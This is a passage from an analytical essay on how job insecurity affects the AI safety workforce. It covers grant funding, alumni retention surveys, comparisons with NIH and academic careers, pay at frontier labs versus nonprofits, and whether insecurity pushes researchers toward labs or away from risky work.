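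The two studies make it likely that some people would leave a job for AI safety work if they had a secure way back, but they are a poor guide to how many. A successful founder can become rich, while a successful grantee usually gets another grant. Many people also enter AI safety because they think the work is urgent, so they may go ahead even without insurance. The French founders had already lost their jobs, and France had a relatively large pool of skilled unemployed people. Neither study examined whether people choose bolder projects once they have started.

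The Canadian result also suggests that a formal right to return to an old job would change little for an engineer who can go back to the old salary at any time, and so already has much of what the law gave Canadian mothers. It should matter more to academics, civil servants and policy specialists, who may find their old positions filled. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered them something close to this right by taking people on loan or secondment from other employers. Sweden gives workers a right to up to six months' leave to start a business, though someone moving into research on a grant might not qualify.

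A funder could copy the French approach by paying people only when they lose their funding. If it promised Daniel six months' pay ($45,000) after a refusal, and the chance of refusal were 30%, the expected cost would be $13,500, which adds 15% to a $90,000 grant. The promise would have to be in writing, given Habryka's doubts about informal ones.

### Does the field select for the young and the well-off?

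People with savings or parents who can help can bear a funding gap most easily, and people with no career to interrupt give up the least by taking a short fellowship. This probably affects who joins the field. Wentworth waited a year for a first grant, which few people with children and no savings could have done.

Most of the data needed to measure the effect are missing. McAleese counted staff and organizations but not ages, savings or dependants. LTFF published how many people applied and how much they received, but not how many could rely on family money. Neither source covers people who never applied because they couldn't afford to.

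Even good data on age would be hard to interpret. The field is new and many of its programmes are for students and recent graduates, so its workers would probably be young even if every job were permanent. Data on wealth would be a better test, particularly if funders compared the savings and family obligations of people who accepted grants with those of people who turned them down.

Guaranteeing people their old jobs back might not make entry into AI safety more equal. In an early draft, Gottlieb and colleagues reported that longer leave had a stronger effect on people with more education, skills and money. If the same is true in AI safety, a guaranteed job after an unpaid year away would mostly help people who could already afford to take that year.

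## Whether insecurity drives people out of the field

Whether job insecurity drives people out of AI safety depends partly on what counts as leaving. A researcher whose grant ends may leave the field for good, or may be doing the same research a month later with funding from another source.

### Three levels of retention

Retention can mean staying in a particular post, in independent or nonprofit AI safety work (counting universities and governments as nonprofit employers), or in AI safety at all. The table shows how several departures count under each definition.

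| What happens | Same post | Independent or nonprofit work | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit closes and a researcher joins another one | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| An independent researcher starts a PhD on alignment | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| An independent researcher joins a frontier lab's safety team | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| A nonprofit analyst takes a job in insurance | Lost | Lost | Lost |
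| A researcher takes a postdoc on another subject and thinks about alignment in the evenings | Lost | Lost | Unclear |

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a researcher describes losing a job when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, eliminated its team working on theories of agency. A little over a month later, the researcher had no new funding but had set up a page for small donations and gone back to research. A count of staff would have recorded a loss to the field even though the researcher was still doing the research. If no money ever came, the researcher would eventually have to stop, so any measure of retention must also specify a date.

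Insecurity drives someone out of the field if they leave but would have stayed in the same work, at the same pay, had their funding been guaranteed for longer. They might leave because the money runs out and nothing replaces it, or quit while funding is still available because they are tired of the uncertainty.

### What surveys of alumni found

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. MATS had first reported five (7%), but two of them had not finished a programme in the period and two more had answered too late to be included.

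In the survey, 78% of respondents were still doing alignment research. Some of the other 22% were probably in the field too, since AI policy work fits neither category well. The survey can't show how many stayed in nonprofit work, because people on safety teams at frontier labs generally gave the same answer as people at nonprofits.

People who left the field are the least likely to answer such a survey, since they have little reason to and may find it embarrassing. The true share of alumni still doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who ignored the survey were, to 90%, if all of them were. It would be 57% if they were half as likely as the respondents to have stayed. MATS warns that its larger 2025 survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

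One respondent in 2024 had spent years applying for any AI safety position compatible with their constraints, and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". This is direct testimony that insecurity was pushing someone out. But they had also begun to doubt that their work would make much difference, and years of unsuccessful applications could have caused that doubt regardless of grant length. Another respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and said they would probably be less committed to the field without the friends they had made at MATS.

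A smaller follow-up covered 36 MATS scholars who continued their research for a further four months in 2024, generally on money from LTFF or Coefficient Giving. About five months after that period ended, MATS had answers from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, and three (17%) had no job or funding. With so few responses, the underlying unemployment rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%, and someone still looking for work after five months has not necessarily left the field.

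Most of the scholars considering independent research worried about its stability, but worries about technical readiness and the small number of jobs were more common across the whole group. MATS gave possible reasons for the unemployment, including a lack of backup plans, gaps in skills or experience, and a shortage of positions.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that about 80% of alumni still worked in the field. Using profiles avoids the problem of people not replying to a survey, but Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and called the result directional. The profiles also include people still on a fellowship, who have not yet had a chance to leave. Seventy-two people (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship, which kept them in the field without giving them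 a secure job.

A commenter on Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) argued that high retention may mean that people circulate among temporary positions. Organizers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, roughly twice McAleese's count of full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because many of the places are short or part-time. The commenter looked for a workforce census that separates people in stable jobs from those who are on fellowships or grants or looking for work, but found none.

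Hazell reports that 45% of people in another survey had considered cutting back or leaving. Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, said on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that it covered people working on several neglected global problems, including factory farming. About 80 self-selected people took part. The most common complaints were difficulty switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%) and burnout (59%). Job insecurity does not appear in Hazell's summary, so the 45% figure is poor evidence that insecurity makes people want to leave. Many people who consider leaving also never do.

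### rmoehn's four years

rmoehn tried for four years to become an alignment researcher, beginning in April 2016 as a research student in Japan and continuing alongside part-time work. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then paid for nine months of work between January 2019 and January 2020. After that, rmoehn applied to LTFF and another small fund. Both refused, and rmoehn announced the decision to leave in March 2020.

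In explaining why this career ended, rmoehn gives a lot of weight to problems other than the refusals. The results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and rmoehn had not built relationships with people who could have convinced the two funds. rmoehn had a bachelor's degree in computer science but knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. rmoehn also could not move to a research hub for family reasons and knew of no alignment organization that would hire a remote worker.

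Short funding may have contributed to some of these problems. AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, accepted rmoehn for its 2020 camp and chose rmoehn's proposal for one of its teams, but rmoehn couldn't raise the money to take part. rmoehn later thought the biggest strategic mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying. People who need a job or grant soon have a reason to make the same mistake.

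After the refusals, rmoehn considered returning to part-time work, filling the gaps and trying again, but didn't feel like it. rmoehn found software development more fun and was always unsure whether the research was useful. A two-year grant would probably have delayed this departure and might have produced better results, but rmoehn could also have made the same decision a year later. rmoehn didn't leave the field completely, and helped AI Safety Camp run its application process the following winter.

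### People who stopped applying

Some people leave even though they might have won another grant. After AI Safety Support closed, several people told Hepburn about their experiences with funders. Some had received funding a couple of times but found the process so bad that they never reapplied, and they gave up their projects or left the field entirely. At least one had drafted a post about it but did not feel comfortable publishing it.

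Hepburn calls these cases a blind spot, because people rarely describe them in public and nobody has the job of collecting them. A funder would have trouble spotting them in its own records, where someone who gave up in frustration looks the same as someone who finished a project and moved on. A rejection can also discourage people who have never applied. In Hepburn's example, a funder rejects a project because a better version might come along. Someone planning a better version then hears about the rejection, wrongly concludes that funders don't want such projects, and gives up.

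Hepburn gives no count. Hepburn had also just criticized LTFF publicly, so people with complaints were more likely to get in touch. They may have objected mainly to slow decisions and unanswered emails. If so, better communication could have kept some of them in the field on grants of the same length.

### Poor fit, weak results and good refusals

Many departures would happen even if every job were permanent. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 essay, describes a well-connected resident on a summer programme who was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and dropped some existing AI safety work. The burnout seemed to have causes besides workload, since the resident already had trouble separating work from personal life and the people around them talked about AI safety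 at lunch and in the evening. The essay also mentions bad managers, roles that suit people poorly and moves that don't work for a partner.

Studies of doctoral students suggest that changing interests can matter more than job prospects. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann followed 854 students at American research universities for three years. About 80% started out interested in an academic career, but a quarter of the students lost that interest. Those who lost it were no more pessimistic about the supply of academic jobs or research funding than those who kept it. Their preferences had changed, and some had come to think less of their own research ability. The students were deciding what to do next, so the finding may not apply to a 40-year-old whose grant is about to end.

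Others want to stay but can't find a job. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise newcomers made organizations extremely selective. Longer grants would give people more time to search but wouldn't fix the shortage of supervisors.

Funders can also be right to refuse a renewal. Hepburn received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in one round but not in a later one, and thought the decision was fair after seeing the new projects that had won. If a funder moves money from a weak project to a strong one and the researcher on the weak project returns to software, the field may be better off even though it has lost someone.

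Good researchers sometimes get poor results. In 2012, Alexander Petersen and colleagues studied the publication records of 300 physicists and built a model of how careers grow. In the model, short contracts made careers more likely to end early because of a random bad spell, even for talented scientists. An alignment researcher on a six-month grant has little time to recover from a failed experiment.

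LTFF's records could help separate these explanations. Applicants rated just above and just below the cutoff for its 2023 hold were probably similar, so comparing how many in each group still work in AI safety would show the effect of going without a grant better than any alumni survey. Researchers have made similar comparisons in other sciences.

### Scientists who narrowly miss a grant

Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang studied early-career applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Their 2019 study compared people who scored just below the cut-off for a standard research grant with those just above it. A near miss predicted more than a 10% chance that the applicant would disappear permanently from the NIH system.

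The near-miss applicants who stayed did better than the narrow winners. About 16% of their later papers were among the most cited 5% in their fields, compared with 13% for the winners. The weakest near-miss applicants may have been the ones who left, which would raise the average of those remaining. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing enough of the least successful winners to match the number who had left, and the near-miss group still did better. A refusal may motivate some people to do better work, although we can't tell from the study how well the people who left would have done if they had stayed.

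People who leave the NIH system also don't necessarily leave science. Some applicants will have found other funders or moved to industry laboratories. Applied to AI safety, the study's measure is closer to staying in grant-funded work than to staying in the field.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found a similar pattern in the Netherlands in 2018. Early-career scientists who scored just above the line for a grant won more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because those below the line applied for later grants less often. Hepburn's reports are more believable given this evidence that one refusal can discourage scientists from applying again, even when their scores are nearly identical to the winners'. However, the people Hepburn describes had won their grants, so they were reacting more to the process than to a refusal.

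### When a renewal comes late

Late renewals are closer to what grant-funded workers in AI safety face. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham examined what happened to laboratories when the NIH was slow to renew a grant. From three months before the interruption to a year after it, affected laboratories cut their spending by 50%, and by over 90% in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees. Laboratories with more grants coped better.

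In 2024, Tham and three co-authors tracked individual employees by linking university payroll records to tax and earnings data. In laboratories with a single main NIH grant, they compared staff whose funding was interrupted for more than 30 days with staff whose funding continued, before and after the interruption. An interruption raised the probability that someone was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of these additional people appeared to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for postdocs and graduate students. Staff who kept working in the United States after an interruption earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

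This is good evidence that even a temporary gap can end research careers, because the NIH had only delayed these grants. It also shows that most people get through one. For every 100 staff in an interrupted laboratory, about three more than usual were out of work in the United States. Some of the others may have left research for other American jobs, which that figure would not show.

AI safety workers face renewals more often than NIH-funded researchers. An NIH grant of this kind usually lasts four or five years, while many individual grants in AI safety last a year or less. If each late renewal pushed out 3% of people, and all five annual renewals came late, about 14% would have left after five years (1 − 0.97⁵). This is only an illustration, since someone who has been through two gaps may be better prepared for a third.

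Other differences make it hard to say whether the effect in AI safety would be larger or smaller. An independent researcher with one funder resembles a laboratory with one grant, but has no university that might pay them during a funding gap. Many AI safety researchers could find well-paid work in software, so a gap is less likely to leave them unemployed and more likely to move them into another field. A foreign researcher at a nonprofit may have to leave the country, as some of the NIH staff probably did. However, alignment research is easier to continue at home on a laptop than biology is without a laboratory.

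### Short contracts and leaving academia

Studies of temporary academic work cover more people but provide weaker evidence about causes. In a 2018 study, Staša Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh used publication records to track scientists in astronomy, ecology and robotics. In the 1960s it took about 35 years for half of a new group of scientists to stop publishing, and by the 2010s it took about five. Over the same period, the share of scientists who never led a paper rose from about 25% to 60%, which they link to the growth of a temporary workforce. Many other things changed in those fifty years, including the number of people trained for each permanent post, so the study can't isolate the effect of short contracts.

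Marek Kwiek and Lukasz Szymula followed more than 140,000 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. People who stop publishing may still do research at a company or work in science policy, so these figures overstate how many left science.

There is also evidence from workers outside science. In 2002, Magnus Sverke, Johnny Hellgren and Katharina Näswall combined the results of 72 studies of job insecurity. Workers who felt insecure were more likely to intend to quit. The correlation was about 0.28, which means insecurity accounted for around 8% of the variation in intentions to quit. Some of the correlation may arise because dissatisfied workers are quicker to see their jobs as insecure.

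Roughly 80% of fellowship alumni remain in AI safety, which seems high compared with these figures, but many of them finished their fellowships only a year or two ago. Academics on temporary contracts often stay for several years before giving up. Alumni surveys at this stage would therefore look similar whether people leave AI safety at the same rate as academia or at a much lower one.

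## Why people move to frontier labs

A researcher who gives up a grant to join the safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI stays in AI safety but leaves independent and nonprofit work. Habryka argued in 2024 that people who face economic pressure while they work out how to reduce the risks from AI predictably tend to end up at the big AI companies, and that the best people are the most likely to go. Habryka made the point in passing, while advising people to negotiate longer grants, and gave no figures.

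The argument depends on four premises:

- people who live on grants are insecure;
- labs offer them more security;
- insecurity decides the move, and not something else about the lab;
- the move is a loss for AI safety.

Many grantees have insecure jobs, though Wentworth's was barely insecure in 2021. Grantees' jobs become less secure when funders run short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted 19.3% of applications between May 2023 and March 2024, about half the rate of the previous sixteen months, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

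A researcher under economic pressure may leave because the next grant is uncertain, or because a lab pays far more and has better equipment. Only the first reason is job insecurity, since the second would exist even if the funder guaranteed the grant for ten years. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask departing grantees whether they would have stayed if the funder had promised the same money for longer.

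### What labs, nonprofits and governments pay

LTFF paid Logan Smith, an alignment researcher, $40,000 every six months for two years. It also gave Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, a one-year stipend of $71,000, which Zhang and colleagues say is substantially less than he could have earned elsewhere. The median software engineer at OpenAI receives $795,000 a year, according to Pin's *AI Compensation Salary Guide*, which cites the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi.

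| Position | Pay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith's LTFF grants | $80,000 a year | Stipend without benefits |
| AI Security Institute researcher, 2026 | £85,000 | Salary, plus a pension contribution of about 29% |
| MATS Residency, 2026 | $155,000 to $285,000 | Fixed-term pay, plus benefits |
| METR cyberforensics specialist, 2026 | $402,048 to $578,583 | Salary, plus benefits |
| OpenAI software engineer, 2026 | $795,000 (median) | Total pay, including shares |

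These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the value of shares can fall and a software engineer's pay is only a rough guide to a safety researcher's. Anthropic's temporary Residency pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so $400,000 seems a cautious estimate of what an experienced researcher could earn at a lab.

Pay also varies widely among the nonprofits in the table. METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, pays at least five times what Smith received.

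### How secure is a lab job?

Lab jobs have no end date and come with benefits and often visa support, but the labs' income depends on a young and volatile industry.

The Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some lab researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to many newly rich technology workers, told Axios that people with a lot of company shares often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

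Labs pay enough for people to save, and savings can protect a worker for longer than any contract. A six-month gap in a grant that pays $100,000 a year costs the researcher $50,000. If a researcher has a 30% chance of such a gap each year, $100,000 saved at a lab would cover two gaps, or on average nearly seven years of grant-funded work (2 ÷ 0.3). Someone could therefore join a lab because grants are insecure, and plan to go back to grants later.

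Shares can make these savings much larger. Anthropic recently had a very successful stock market flotation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Its employees' shares now have a market price, although newly listed companies usually limit when staff can sell.

### A $15,000 risk and a $300,000 pay gap

Suppose a researcher has a $100,000 grant and a 30% chance each year of six months without pay. The average loss is:

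0.30 × 6/12 × $100,000 = $15,000 a year

A lab job at $400,000 pays $300,000 more than the grant, which is twenty times the average loss from job insecurity. A funder that removed the risk completely would close less than 5% of the gap in expected pay. On these numbers, higher pay is a much stronger reason to move to a lab than job insecurity.

Dollar totals understate how much insecurity pushes researchers toward labs, though, because an extra $100,000 matters less to someone who is already well paid, and a month without income hurts more than the missing pay suggests. The assumption used for Daniel, that halving someone's income hurts equally at any income level, accounts for both. Moving from $100,000 to $400,000 doubles the researcher's income twice. If the researcher has no savings and lives on $1,000 a month from relatives during a gap, instead of $8,333, their income halves about three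 times. Gaps take up 15% of months on average, so the insecurity is equivalent to about 0.46 of a halving. The table compares this with the two doublings from the lab's pay.

| How the researcher values the money | Size of the push, as a share of the pull of pay |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 5% |
| Extra money matters less at higher incomes, and savings spread the loss | 12% |
| The same, but with no savings and $1,000 a month during a gap | 23% |

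A lack of savings therefore makes insecurity much more important, but pay still counts for about four times as much.

Even a small financial loss from job insecurity can lead some researchers to move to a lab. People who live on grants have often already turned down higher pay because they want to choose their own research or distrust the labs. For example, a researcher might be willing to give up as much as $310,000 a year to stay independent. That researcher would turn down a lab job paying $300,000 more if their grant were guaranteed, but would take it if insecure funding added an average loss of $15,000 a year, bringing the total to $315,000.

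Job insecurity changes the decision only for people whose limit falls between those two figures. If researchers' limits were spread evenly from zero to $600,000, 2.5% of them would fall in that range. The real distribution is unknown, and many grantees have no lab offer to accept.

### Visas, children and policy careers

A foreign researcher who loses a job may also have to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B generally can't live on an individual grant, so the alternative to a lab job here is a $100,000 job at a small nonprofit. Suppose this job also has a 30% chance of ending each year. With six weeks' notice, the researcher would have about an even chance of finding a new sponsor in time, which leaves about a 15% yearly chance of having to leave. If the researcher would pay $200,000 to avoid leaving, that risk adds $30,000 to the yearly cost of job insecurity, for a total of about $45,000.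 That is three times the cost for a citizen, but still well below the pay gap, and a lab job carries some of the same risk.

Having children makes both job insecurity and a lab's salary matter more. A parent can't cut household spending to $1,000 a month, so a gap between grants means borrowing or moving. Parents also have more use for a lab's salary, especially in San Francisco, where rent and childcare are expensive. When a researcher joins a lab soon after having a child, an observer can't tell whether insecurity or salary mattered more.

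Insecurity may matter more for policy staff, because few outside employers need their knowledge and companies probably compete less for them than for engineers. Suppose a policy analyst earns $100,000 at a nonprofit, could earn $180,000 at a lab, and would need nine months to find another job. With the same 30% chance of losing the current job, the expected loss is $22,500, or 28% of the pay gap, compared with 5% for the technical researcher. All these figures are assumptions, and a lower lab salary would raise the percentage.

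Joining a lab can also limit an analyst's policy career, because some of the people they later hope to work with may see a former lab employee as a representative of industry. This may have happened to Burns.

### METR's unfilled jobs

METR is a useful test of whether people move to labs mainly for security, because it removes much of the insecurity of grant-funded work. METR's *Careers* lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", pension matching up to 8% of salary, several kinds of insurance and 21 weeks of parental leave. If security is the main reason people choose labs, METR should find it easier to hire than most nonprofits do.

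METR, which had 35 staff in August 2026, offered up to $503,000 a year that month and still could not find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, said that the organization could raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of talent.

METR's general careers page lists no salaries, but the reported figure is consistent with a job advert that METR posted at the end of August. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on the advert, gives the salary range as $402,048 to $578,583.

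A shortage of suitable people could explain METR's difficulty even if labs weren't competing for them. In an older advert for a leadership role, METR wanted one person with management ability, engineering talent and good research judgement, and suggested former founders and chief technology officers as candidates. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found the same shortage among organizations that might audit AI companies. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

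The top of METR's advertised pay range is more than $200,000 below the OpenAI median, because METR has no shares to give. It also can't offer a lab's computing power or a direct say in how a company trains its models. METR depends on donations, so its staff are not completely secure either, though Barnes's account suggests that money is not a pressing worry.

METR's experience is therefore evidence that good pay and benefits don't guarantee recruits, but it doesn't show that job insecurity is unimportant at other organizations. A record of why candidates turned down METR's offers and where they went would be far more informative.

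### Computing power, freedom and colleagues

Axios's reporting on lab researchers lists several attractions unrelated to job insecurity. Top researchers said they care about access to computing power, influence over what their company builds and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. Status and ideology matter too. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded startup, because being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health, and reportedly went back to OpenAI within days. But these are star researchers, and a 25-year-old on a first grant may have much less choice.

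Some safety research needs very little computing power. LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for a study of how well AI models follow instructions on unfamiliar tasks, and according to Zhang and colleagues it led to a published paper and a benchmark. A researcher who wants to study how a frontier model changes during training can't do it on that budget, and may need access that only a lab can give, however long the grant lasts.

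Some people also move to labs to have colleagues. The MATS alumnus who found independent research "lonesome" might have been happier in a lab, a university or a shared office, even if the grant for independent work had been guaranteed for five years.

Scientists in other fields accept salaries about 20% lower for industry research jobs that allow them to publish than for similar jobs that forbid it, according to studies cited in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). On a salary of $400,000, that would be $80,000, more than five times the $15,000 cost of insecurity in the example. If safety researchers value publishing as much, a lab's rules on publishing could affect recruitment more than the length of a competing grant.

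Universities have also lost many AI researchers to companies. Sanders and Schneier describe a model, based on nearly seven million papers, that compared highly cited researchers about five years into their careers with ten-year veterans whose work received average citations. The first group was 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year. Early-career academics often have no permanent post, so insecurity may be one reason, but companies also compete hardest for people whose work is widely cited. Because the groups differ in both career stage and citations, the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

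### Where grantees and MATS alumni went

The clearest example of researchers moving from grants to a lab is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In 2023 Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and others used sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. LTFF supported both Smith and Cunningham. Anthropic later published similar research, and the LTFF report's main author believed that Anthropic had hired some of the fund's independent researchers to continue this work.

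Zhang and colleagues don't say who Anthropic hired, how many people it hired, or why they moved. LTFF was running low on money in 2023, so job insecurity could have contributed. But anyone who wanted to try the method on much larger models had a strong research reason to join Anthropic even with secure funding.

LTFF's records could also help test whether insecurity pushes people towards labs. If it does, more grantees should have moved to labs after the fund raised its standards in late 2022 and again in 2023. A rise alone would not prove that insecurity was the cause, since labs were probably also hiring more. To help separate the two effects, researchers could compare grantees who had just won a renewal with those who would soon need one.

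The best-known figures on where MATS alumni work are unusable for this purpose. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. A later analysis splits 106 of the respondents into cohorts of 4 to 20 people and lists between 50% and 100% of each cohort at a frontier lab, a total of 86 people, or 81%. The same table lists 101 of the 106 at AI safety organizations, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups.

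Some overlap makes sense, because a member of a lab's safety team could count as both. But the total of 86 would be slightly more than all the technical safety staff McAleese found at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. The analysis also states that 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety nonprofits or companies, which is hard to reconcile with its own table. A coding error seems the most likely explanation. Even with correct coding, the skewed sample would be a problem.

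In its publicity for the summer 2026 programme, MATS counts 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but it doesn't report what share work at frontier labs. Around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups, which would be up to 45 people who chose work that is usually less secure than a lab job.

In McAleese's count, only 14% of technical staff worked at the three labs. Even if the true number at the labs were twice as high, most technical safety workers in 2025 would have worked elsewhere. This is only a rough check on Habryka's claim, which was about the best people, because a headcount doesn't show who they are.

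### People who left labs in 2026

Some researchers have left frontier labs instead. In September 2026 Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, announced a move to METR. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels was also moving from Google DeepMind to independent safety research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week as Benton's announcement, with a warning about the dangers of AI that was widely shared online.

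In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that governments are unlikely to restrain AI development while outsiders cannot see what is happening inside the companies. Benton left Anthropic for METR to show that independent checks are possible. These reasons have little to do with pay or job security.

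These departures show that some people will leave a lab for work they think is more useful. But there have been few of them, and researchers who resign publicly are unlikely to be typical. Benton also moved to one of the best-paying nonprofits in the field. Lab pay may have made it easier for all three to take a risk that would be harder for a researcher who had spent the same years on grants.

### Is a move to a lab a loss for safety?

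Whether a move to a lab does harm depends first on the person's work there. According to MATS, three of its alumni reported in 2024 that they were working on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and improving it generally makes models more capable. One of the two combined this with alignment work, and the third alumnus worked with startups meant to improve AI safety, so even this small group is hard to classify.

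Safety research can also make models more useful. LTFF's managers worried about this when they funded two researchers to turn work on steering language models into an academic paper, because better steering could make the models more profitable and speed up development. Independent researchers can therefore contribute to capabilities too, though a lab can use findings faster when they come from its own staff.

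There is a good case for doing some research at a frontier lab. A senior figure in AI safety told LTFF's managers that Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders was much more valuable than the independent work published around the same time, because only Anthropic's provided enough evidence to be worth building on. Zhang and colleagues call this argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. If it is right, the researchers Anthropic hired may have achieved more there than they could have on another grant.

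Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, describes a wider reason in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Much of the field's money and labour now goes into a plan to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up capabilities. Labs control the strongest models, so people who want to work on that plan have an obvious reason to join one. Critics of the plan have long argued that any system strong enough to help would already be dangerous, and people who agree with them will see researchers' moves to labs as a loss.

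Benton writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The worry about being replaced is a reason to think that a good person does some good inside a lab. But a small nonprofit that loses its only senior researcher may be unable to find a replacement, given the shortage of people who can supervise newcomers.

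Independent auditing probably suffers most when people join labs, because auditors have to be outside the companies they check. An evaluator who leaves METR for OpenAI can still do useful safety work but can no longer provide an independent opinion of OpenAI. Demand for auditors may soon grow, because a bill in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin reports that there are too few qualified people to staff such a system.

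When METR hires a researcher from another nonprofit, that nonprofit has a vacancy to fill, just as it would if the researcher had left for Anthropic. But one METR employee wrote that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical AI safety jobs before joining. A critic replied that about half the listed staff had been around the field for four to eight years.

### Shares and speaking freely

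People whose financial security depends on company shares have a reason to protect the company's value. Coxon left Anthropic after four months and told Axios that staff must stay for six before their shares vest and become their own. Coxon therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, but still held shares in OpenAI, a competitor and previous employer.

Concern about the share price probably does little to deter most employees from criticizing their company. Someone with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000 if their criticism lowered the price by 1%, and few employees could move the price that much. Dismissal would cost them a salary of several hundred thousand dollars and any unvested shares. People with large savings can bear that loss more easily, so the wealth that gives them a stake in the company can also make them freer to criticize it.

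Some lab employees do speak out. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, but a senior researcher whom competitors would gladly hire is in a stronger position to speak out than a junior one on a work visa. Public statements also can't show how many people decided to keep quiet.

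Researchers who work outside a lab can still depend on it. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have given it access to their models and free usage. According to Ottenheimer, METR worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate a 2026 security incident involving the company's AI agents, used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, and had to let OpenAI redact the report. METR's staff don't lose pay if OpenAI dislikes their conclusions, but the organization could lose access it needs for the next investigation.

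Grantees who don't need that access can criticize a lab at less risk to themselves, as long as their funders don't mind. Funders may become more likely to mind, because lab employees are becoming important donors to AI safety. A lab employee who gives away $100,000 a year could pay for an independent researcher. That would replace much of what the field lost when the donor joined the lab, but the researcher's income would depend partly on the value of the company's shares.

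## Whether insecurity makes researchers avoid risky work

Researchers who stay in grant-funded work may respond to insecurity by changing what they work on. Someone who must show results in six months has a reason to pick a project that can produce them in that time, even if a slower one would be more valuable.

### What counts as risky research

Research is risky, in the sense used here, if it will probably produce nothing publishable but has a small chance of producing something very valuable. Developing a new mathematical theory of how AI agents form goals is risky. Running an established safety test on a newly released model is fairly safe, because the researcher will almost certainly have something to report.

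Funders may be glad to pay for a risky project if it excites them, and they may avoid a safe one for reasons unrelated to risk. For example, an analyst will almost certainly finish a report on state AI legislation, but charities may be reluctant to pay for it because of legal limits on lobbying. More time helps a researcher whose project might fail, but someone whose project is unpopular with funders needs a different funder.

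*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They approved the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose the funding if he didn't get strong evidence in time. He got it within four years, and the next set of reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

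The threat of losing a grant doesn't deter every scientist from risky work. But those who took such risks and won a Nobel Prize are better known than those who lost their laboratories.

### A safe and a risky project under two horizons

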